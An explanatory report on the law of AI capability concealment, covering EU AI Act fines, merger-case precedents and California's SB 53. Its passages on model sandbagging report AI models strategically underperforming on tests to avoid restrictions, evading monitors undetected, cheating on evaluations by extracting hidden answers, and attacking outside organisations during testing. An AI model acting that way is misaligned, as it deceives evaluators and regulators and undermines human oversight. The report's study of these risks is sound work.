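# Legal penalties, whistleblower protection and liability for concealing what an AI model can do

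## What it means for a developer to conceal a model's capabilities

Capability concealment, also called developer sandbagging, is when a developer deliberately understates what its AI model can do to regulators, evaluators or the public. It has become more important legally because laws and company policies increasingly tie a developer's duties to its model's capabilities. A developer whose model can help someone make a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computer systems without human help, faces extra testing, delays and limits on sale that it would not face with a weaker model.

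The developer is also the main source of information about the model. It runs most of the tests, known as capability evaluations, and publishes the results in a document usually called a system card or model report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "information deficit" between industry and government, and argue that policymakers cannot assess the risks of these systems for themselves without comparable information. Outside testers supply only some of the missing information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, and auditors doing the lightest kind of audit largely take the company's statements at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment.

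Several laws apply when a developer conceals a model's capabilities. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 have rules on false or misleading information about AI models, and older laws forbid lying to government agencies, investors and customers in any industry.

### Forms of concealment

Concealment can take at least four forms, and one report may combine several of them.

- Weak testing presented as full testing. The developer makes little effort to bring out the model's ability, then reports the result as the model's limit.
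- Results left out. The report covers the tests on which the model did poorly and omits one on which it did well.
- A weaker version handed to evaluators. Outside testers examine a model less able than the one the company uses or sells, and believe that they have examined the real one.
- A misleading summary. Each figure is correct, but the conclusion placed on top of the figures gives a false picture.

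A developer that conceals a model's capabilities will often have to make a specific false statement. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published a list of the assurances OpenAI gave it for an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that the model's relevant capabilities "were not artificially suppressed", that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed for its assessment that these statements were true but did not verify them, and nothing suggests they were false. A developer that had weakened the model or held back a result could not honestly have given these assurances, and a court could compare such specific written statements with the facts.

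Misleading summaries are harder to identify. AI companies keep many versions of a model at once, including internal research models and variants for particular customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a favourable finding about one version can be true but may still mislead readers who apply it to the whole company. This can happen without bad intent.

Omissions are also weak evidence of concealment, because developers routinely leave out a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared published reports with a checklist of what a reader needs to judge a chemical or biological test. OpenAI's report on o3 met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Because such gaps are common, a missing result is suspicious only if someone can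 show that it existed and that the developer had a reason to omit it.

### Under-elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, through better prompts, software tools, further training or repeated attempts. Under-elicitation means doing too little of this. Like concealment, it produces a reported score below what the model can do, but the cause may be haste or lack of skill.

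Even a competent, honest tester can greatly underestimate what a model can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max using its own scaffold, the software that lets a model act on a computer. Its preliminary estimate with OpenAI's Codex scaffold was under one hour, though METR could not run exactly the same tasks. A tester who had used only the Codex scaffold would have reported less than half the time horizon that METR found with its own.

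The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The same document compares what eight developers disclosed about their methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several, while the entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". These five may have tested poorly, or they may only have reported their testing poorly.

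Under-elicitation becomes concealment when the developer knows that its testing was weak and presents it as thorough. The case is less clear when a company deliberately chooses weak tests to avoid learning what its model can do, so that it has no damaging result to hide. Whether the law treats this as equivalent to knowledge depends on the statute and on doctrines about corporate knowledge.

### Model sandbagging

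A model may also underperform strategically on its own. Researchers often use "sandbagging" for both this and the developer's conduct. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines it as strategic underperformance initiated by either the developers or the AI system. The two have to be distinguished for legal purposes because a developer may not know what its model has done.

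In one experiment, the model Mistral Large was instructed to do as well as possible on mathematics questions. While working through some files, it found a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it scored too well. It then underperformed, although nobody had told it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar results in other experiments where models learned that high scores would trigger restrictions. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* lists underperforming to avoid having capabilities removed as one of GPT-5's behaviours.

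Researchers disagree about how far this applies to models in ordinary use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read human intentions into ambiguous behaviour. They distinguish a model's capability to deceive, which an experimenter can demonstrate by telling it to deceive, from its propensity to deceive unprompted, and they ask for proper control conditions and less reliance on anecdote. The same caution applies to inferring a developer's intent from a model's low score.

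A developer makes a false report innocently if its model has fooled it, but that defence weakens as warnings accumulate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model could strategically underperform without detection in adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. A company that has published such a finding has reason to distrust a surprisingly low score and would find it harder to defend reporting one without qualification.

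### Overstatement

Companies also exaggerate what their models can do, to attract customers and investors. This is the opposite of concealment, and the victims are usually people who paid too much. Exaggeration may break laws on misleading statements, but it does not help a developer escape a safety duty. The same company can want its model to sound powerful to buyers and harmless to regulators, and its contradictory statements may later serve as evidence.

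The same test results can be used to overstate or understate what a model can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded none of the figures as robust and published all of them with its reasons. A developer could have quoted only the highest figure in an advertisement or only the lowest to a regulator. Quoting the lowest would not by itself be concealment, because it follows METR's standard method. Much would depend on whether the developer had reason to think it too low and on what the regulator had asked for.

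### The incentive

A developer has the clearest motive to conceal a model's capabilities when a rule or policy contains a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks, has a level called "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

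OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the designation, the first at that level for any OpenAI model. The evidence came from benchmarks and from expert assessments in which Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and turned them into a working chain of attacks.

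Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. At launch, it planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the checks could affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that a flagged task would stop for customers who connect their own software to the model.

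OpenAI disclosed the capability, so this case illustrates only the incentive to conceal. A developer that reported a similar model as just short of the Critical threshold could have avoided weeks of delay and sold the full product. It might have done so without saying anything false. In early August, a statement that testing had not established Critical capability would have been literally accurate but would have misled most readers. OpenAI also sets the threshold itself and decides whether a model has crossed it.

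Legal thresholds differ in how much a poor test result can help a developer avoid them. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would come under these duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer cannot get below a computing threshold by testing badly, and would instead have to misstate the amount of computation, which leaves different records from those of a test.

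### Legal terms

A statement is material if it could affect the decision of the person who receives it. Many laws do not require that the recipient was actually fooled. Materiality is easier to show when the decision depends on a threshold. Understating a model's score by a few points may be decisive if it puts the reported score on the other side of the threshold from the true one, and trivial otherwise.

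Laws also differ in the state of mind they require. Suppose that a developer tells a regulator that its model cannot attack hardened systems, when one of its own test runs had shown that it can. From the least demanding standard to the most, the possibilities are these:

- Strict liability: the statement was false, and the reason does not matter.
- Negligence: a reasonably careful developer would have caught the error. Perhaps nobody checked whether the latest results had reached the author of the report.
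- Recklessness: the person responsible was aware of a serious risk that the statement was false and made it anyway, for instance after an engineer's warning.
- Knowledge: that person had seen the test run and knew that the statement was untrue.
- Wilfulness: the person acted deliberately and, under many US criminal statutes, also knew that the conduct was unlawful. The exact meaning varies from one statute to another.

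Scienter is the guilty state of mind that fraud statutes require, usually knowledge or recklessness. Concealing a capability is deliberate by definition, so proving it means proving intent, but an enforcer does not always have to prove that much. Article 101 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, provides for fines on providers of general-purpose models that supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information "intentionally or negligently". A regulator acting under such a rule can penalise a careless report without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

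In an ordinary US civil case, the claimant must show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not, whereas a criminal prosecutor must prove every element, including state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt. The difference matters considerably when a capability is in dispute. METR's 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and a prosecutor could hardly prove from such a measurement alone that a developer's lower figure was false. The prosecutor would probably have to rely mostly on internal messages and testimony from people who saw the results.

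### The steps of a case

Proving concealment in law takes five steps, and a case that fails at any of the first three normally fails entirely.

1. The statement and the law it breaks. The case needs a particular statement, or an omission where the developer had a duty to speak, and a particular recipient. The same sentence may break one law when a company sends it to a regulator, another when it appears in a filing for investors, and possibly none in a blog post.
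2. The gap between reported and real capability. The comparison is with what the model could do when the developer made the statement. Retesting may reveal more ability, but a technique that somebody invented a year later does not show that the original report was dishonest.
3. The state of mind. In a large company the engineer who saw the result and the executive who signed the report may be different people, so that the law has to settle whose knowledge counts as the company's.
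4. The witness. Employees, contractors and outside testers may know of a gap that no published document reveals. They risk retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for reporting wrongdoing, and may have signed confidentiality agreements. METR noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block it from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information, although METR changed no conclusions as a result of the company's review.
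5. The sanction. A fine, an injunction or a prison term deters concealment only if its size, discounted by the chance that the developer escapes detection, outweighs what the developer gains by avoiding a delay or a limit on sales.

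## EU penalties for misleading information about general-purpose AI models

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The chapter places duties on the "provider", the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

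The Act has no specific offence of concealing a model's capabilities, but a provider must notify, document, test and answer questions about its model, and it can break the law at any of these stages.

### Notification

The extra duties for the most capable models begin with a notification. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's condition for high capability, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. In practice, the trigger is usually a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, which the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes as under review. A developer planning a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model is finished.

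A provider whose model crosses the threshold may submit, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. According to the Commission's FAQ, the provider may argue that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. A provider would have an especially strong incentive to understate those capabilities here, because persuading the Commission would free it from the extra duties altogether.

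The procedure makes this harder to exploit because the provider has to substantiate its arguments, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers them. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the computing threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. A provider that fails to notify the Commission may therefore still have its model designated, and may also be fined for not notifying. The provider may ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and only with new reasons.

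### Documentation and testing

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, except for some providers of open-source models without systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this documentation includes the model's testing process and evaluation results. These providers must give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations".

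A developer concealing a capability would have to keep these documents consistent with each other and with any public system card. A company building on the model might notice that it can do more than the documentation suggests. As Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, such a company has a statutory right to complain to the AI Office, which can base an inquiry on a well-supported complaint.

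Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and document their adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

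Article 55 covers the quality of a developer's tests as well as its reporting. A developer that tests a model weakly and reports the low scores accurately may have supplied no false information, but it may still have broken its duty to evaluate the model properly. The Commission could then fine it for negligent testing without showing that anyone at the company knew the model's real capability. But the Commission would have to establish what state-of-the-art testing required at the time, which experts may dispute.

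### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission assessed it as adequate in August 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Three of its requirements directly concern concealment.

- **Elicitation.** Besides minimising under-elicitation, signatories must minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. Their elicitation must also match what people trying to misuse the model could realistically achieve.
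- **Model reports.** A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, although it can sometimes send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report explains how the company ran and scored its evaluations and how it elicited the model's abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
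- **Outside evaluators.** Qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A signatory may do without them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

The random samples can reveal weak testing that a table of scores would not show. For example, a reviewer may be able to see that a model scored badly because its software tools kept failing. Five samples are too few to find a rare problem, but the AI Office can ask for more.

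Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, while other providers have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Unlike meeting a harmonised standard, following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

Signatories also received more lenient treatment in the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. According to the FAQ, the AI Office would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

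Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Meta declined to sign in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine, but a signatory makes many specific written claims about its testing, and the Commission can compare each with the company's internal records.

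### Requests for information

The Commission can demand the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf.

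The Commission's requests for information can make a company replace a vague public claim with a precise statement that has legal consequences. For example, a company might write in a blog post that its testing had not established a dangerous capability. If the Commission asked for every result from the relevant tests, including those the company left out of its report, an accurate but selective answer would be incomplete.

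The people authorised to represent the company, by law or by its statutes, must supply the answer. They will usually be directors or senior managers, who may never have seen the tests. Authorised lawyers may answer for the company, but it remains "fully responsible" if what they supply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Fines under Article 101 apply only to providers, not to the individuals who approve the answer.

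### The Commission's own tests

If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. In either case, it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model, or through other means, including source code.

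The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July 2026. The Commission can request:

- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees
- the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test.

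The provider must make sure that technical constraints do not materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of what the testers do.

These powers address concealment by a developer that gives outside testers a weaker version of its model. Testers with employee-level access can check which versions exist and compare them, and a developer that cannot log their work will find it harder to tailor the model to their tests. The provider can object to an expert who does not meet the Act's criteria. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because they often work for the companies they test.

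A provider that refuses the Commission access to a model risks a fine. The Commission still needs a reason to test the model and enough skill to bring out an ability that the developer has reported as absent.

### Corrective measures

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If the Commission's own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the provider to take measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

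Article 93's provision on compliance measures does not mention Article 55, so it gives the Commission no express power to request better testing as a compliance measure. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaking Article 55.

If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the proceedings. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen the proceedings if it closed them on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

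In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, on the basis of an apparent infringement. These measures may include keeping a model off the market, so a developer that concealed a capability to avoid a delayed launch could face a delay anyway. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and thinks that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

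### Fines under Article 101

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, and a start-up with no revenue could still face a fine of up to €15 million.

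The European Commission's Article 101 page lists four grounds, and each requires the provider to have acted intentionally or negligently:

- It infringed the relevant provisions of the Act.
- It failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- It failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93.
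- It failed to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Act does not define "incorrect", "incomplete" or "misleading". In ordinary use, a false test score is incorrect, a list of results that omits a relevant test is incomplete, and accurate figures presented with a false conclusion are misleading. Article 101 does not require the Commission to show that it believed the statement or that the provider gained from making it.

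It is unclear whether the words about misleading information cover only replies to Article 91 requests. The sentence structure suggests they might, and Article 91 requires each request to warn of this fine. A broader reading would also cover false statements in notifications and model reports. The difference may matter little in practice, because a false notification may itself infringe Article 52, which is a separate ground for a fine, and the Commission can always send a formal request asking the provider to confirm its earlier claims.

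The Commission must set a proportionate fine based on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice, but Article 101 does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. A company that followed most of the Code could reasonably ask for a reduction, while one that signed the Code and then falsified its model report may face a higher fine.

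Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the case file under strict conditions. Information in the provider's reply must also be correct, complete and not misleading. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

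The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. The period restarts if the Commission requests information, requests access to the model or opens proceedings, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The regulation does not settle whether leaving a false report uncorrected counts as continuing conduct, which could matter because concealment may come to light only after several years.

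### Information given to national authorities

A separate rule, Article 99(5), covers misleading information that a company gives when answering a request from a national authority or a notified body, an independent organisation that checks certain products before sale. These authorities and bodies deal mainly with AI systems, the finished products that use a model. A developer that also sells a hiring tool built on its own model could therefore give information about that model under both rules.

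| | Article 101 | Article 99(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The Commission | National authorities and notified bodies |
| Main subject | General-purpose AI models | AI systems |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher (the lower figure for small companies) |
| State of mind | Intent or negligence required | Not part of the definition, but relevant to the amount |

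artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the text of Article 99(5), which covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", the same words as in Article 101. The maximum fine is lower, but an authority may have less to prove, because the provision does not mention intent or negligence. National law may add its own requirements. A false statement about a frontier model's dangerous capabilities will normally fall under Article 101, since the Commission supervises the providers of those models.

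### Fines in merger cases

The Commission has long fined companies for giving misleading information in merger cases, and its decisions suggest how it may apply Article 101 of the AI Act. Companies planning a large takeover must notify the Commission and answer its questions. If they intentionally or negligently supply incorrect or misleading information, the EU Merger Regulation allows a fine of up to 1% of turnover. The Commission bases the fine on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as it must under Article 101.

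In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million over its purchase of WhatsApp. When Facebook notified the deal in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. It repeated this in reply to a request for information. In 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed users' phone numbers to be linked with their Facebook identities.

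The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014, and that Facebook staff had known this and known that the issue mattered to the merger review. It concluded that Facebook had been at least negligent, and did not have to prove that anyone had planned to deceive it. The false statements had not changed the outcome of the review, but the Commission still considered them serious because they had deprived it of relevant information. It lowered the fine because Facebook had cooperated.

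In April 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million for giving incorrect information when it sought approval to buy LM Wind, a maker of wind turbine blades. In January 2017 General Electric had told the Commission that it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. The Commission learned from a third party that the company was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. General Electric withdrew its notification and submitted a corrected one, and the Commission approved the purchase but still fined the company for the original statement. The Commission again found that the company had been at least negligent. The missing information was also relevant to the review of Siemens' merger with Gamesa, a competing wind turbine business.

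General Electric's conduct closely resembles capability concealment, because the company understated to a regulator what its technology could do while telling customers more. The Facebook and General Electric cases suggest that the Commission will examine what employees knew and will not accept a harmless outcome as a complete defence. Both fines were well below the 1% limit, at about 0.4% of 2016 revenue for Facebook and about 0.05% of 2018 revenue for General Electric. A fine under Article 101 may also be well below 3% of turnover, which affects how much it deters concealment.

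The comparison has limits. An email or a sales presentation could settle whether General Electric was offering a 12-megawatt turbine, but whether a model could carry out a cyberattack may depend on how someone tested it. The merger cases will be most useful where a developer had a clear result and reported something else, and less useful where experts disagree about what the results meant.

### Statements outside the Act

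Many misleading statements about AI models do not fall under these rules, because the chapter on general-purpose models applies only to models that a provider places on the EU market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Act also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

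A developer could therefore understate the capabilities of a model without breaking the AI Act if it offers the model only in the United States, or keeps it for genuine research and never plans to release it. Statements to investors, journalists or a private evaluator are not statements to the Commission, although the Commission could use them as evidence that the developer later gave it a false answer.

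The boundary is less clear for models that a company uses internally. Under the European Commission's FAQ, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), drawing on recital 97 of the Act, also suggests that a provider that builds a model into its own AI system cannot claim the exception for internal use if the model has systemic risk. A developer that uses its most advanced model to write the code of its commercial products might therefore have duties for that model even if no customer can use it.

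The Commission's guidance does not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duty to notify can also begin during training, which complicates the exclusion for unreleased models. A provider that intends to sell a model in the EU would probably not be free to lie in its notification merely because the model was not yet on sale.

### Enforcement since August 2026

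The AI Office prefers to begin with informal meetings, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when these are not enough. It used those powers within weeks of receiving them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday.

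Some requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

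The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined if it answers and misleads the AI Office. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A provider would therefore take a considerable risk by treating the request as optional. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel for people with inside knowledge of AI providers.

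The most prominent cases so far concern security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during testing. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and noted that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached.

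The Commission asked both companies about the incidents and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the Commission had sent each company two requests and had received their replies by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not fined either company, and its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

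Nothing in these reports suggests that either company hid what its models could do, and both had disclosed the incidents themselves. The dispute is about whether the research exemption covers attacks that happened during internal testing, or whether the attacks reveal a failure to assess risks as Article 55 requires. The answer will also affect concealment cases, because developers often learn about dangerous capabilities during internal testing, before release. If the Commission found a company's reply to it misleading, it could probably fine the company for that reply even if the research exemption covered the incident itself.

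## State laws in California, New York and Illinois against false statements about AI risk

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 bans certain false statements no matter who receives them, so a developer could break it in a system card, a blog post, an interview or a letter to a state agency. By contrast, the EU AI Act's rules on misleading information mainly concern what a provider tells the authorities. SB 53 also covers unreleased models, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk from developing, storing or using a model.

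### The banned statements

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards this total. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements on three subjects:

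| Subject of the statement | Who must not make it | Who can face SB 53's civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| The developer's management of catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| The developer's implementation of, or compliance with, its own published framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

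The statute's penalty section covers any statement that violates the subdivision on false statements, and that subdivision includes all three subjects. Some secondary accounts describe the ban too narrowly. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) mentions penalties only for false statements about compliance, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, also mentions only compliance. Read that way, the law would let a company lie about the danger of its model as long as it told the truth about its procedures.

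SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk still breaks the law, but faces no civil penalty under it. This could matter for a start-up that has raised enough money to train a very large model but has little revenue. California might still sue under its general unfair competition law, since SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws.

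### When an understated capability breaks the ban

SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, a developer's management of that risk, and its compliance with its framework. A developer that understates a model's capability breaks the ban only if it also misrepresents one of these.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

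- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The ban clearly applies if a developer announces that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon after its own test showed that it can. It probably also applies to a false claim that a model cannot attack well-defended computer systems by itself, if such an attack could plausibly cause damage on the required scale.

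Other dangerous capabilities fall outside the definition. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a developer could understate how much its model helps a human hacker who directs each step without breaking the ban. The definition also leaves out persuasion, although the EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation. The definition doesn't list the ability to speed up AI research either, so a false statement about that ability would break the ban only if it misrepresented one of the listed dangers, such as loss of control.

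Whether the ban covers a test score can depend on how the developer uses it. A falsely low score on a general programming test is not in itself a statement about catastrophic risk, but it becomes one if the developer cites it as evidence that its model could not carry out a major cyberattack.

A violation is harder to prove when a model's safety depends on safeguards. Suppose a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon but refuses nearly every request to do so, and the developer writes that the released model poses no catastrophic risk. The statement may be true, even though many readers would conclude that the model lacks this ability. To win, the state would have to show that the statement was misleading about how the developer manages the risk, because it hid that safety depended on the refusals.

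A developer could also rely on an exclusion for information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It might argue that its model only repeated what anyone could find in textbooks. The two sides would then dispute how much the model added by selecting, combining and explaining the information.

False statements about compliance may be easier to prove. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a test result crossed a threshold and the developer reported that it had not, the state could compare the report with the test record and would not have to prove that a catastrophe was foreseeable.

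Whether weak testing violates SB 53 depends on what the developer's framework promises, and the developer writes the framework itself. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures it requires. A developer whose framework promises only modest testing can test weakly, report the low scores accurately and comply with SB 53. The same developer might have broken its duty under the AI Act to use state-of-the-art methods. It could violate SB 53 if it described its weak testing as thorough.

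### Omissions and redactions

The ban covers statements, so silence does not break it. But large developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report if it includes this information.

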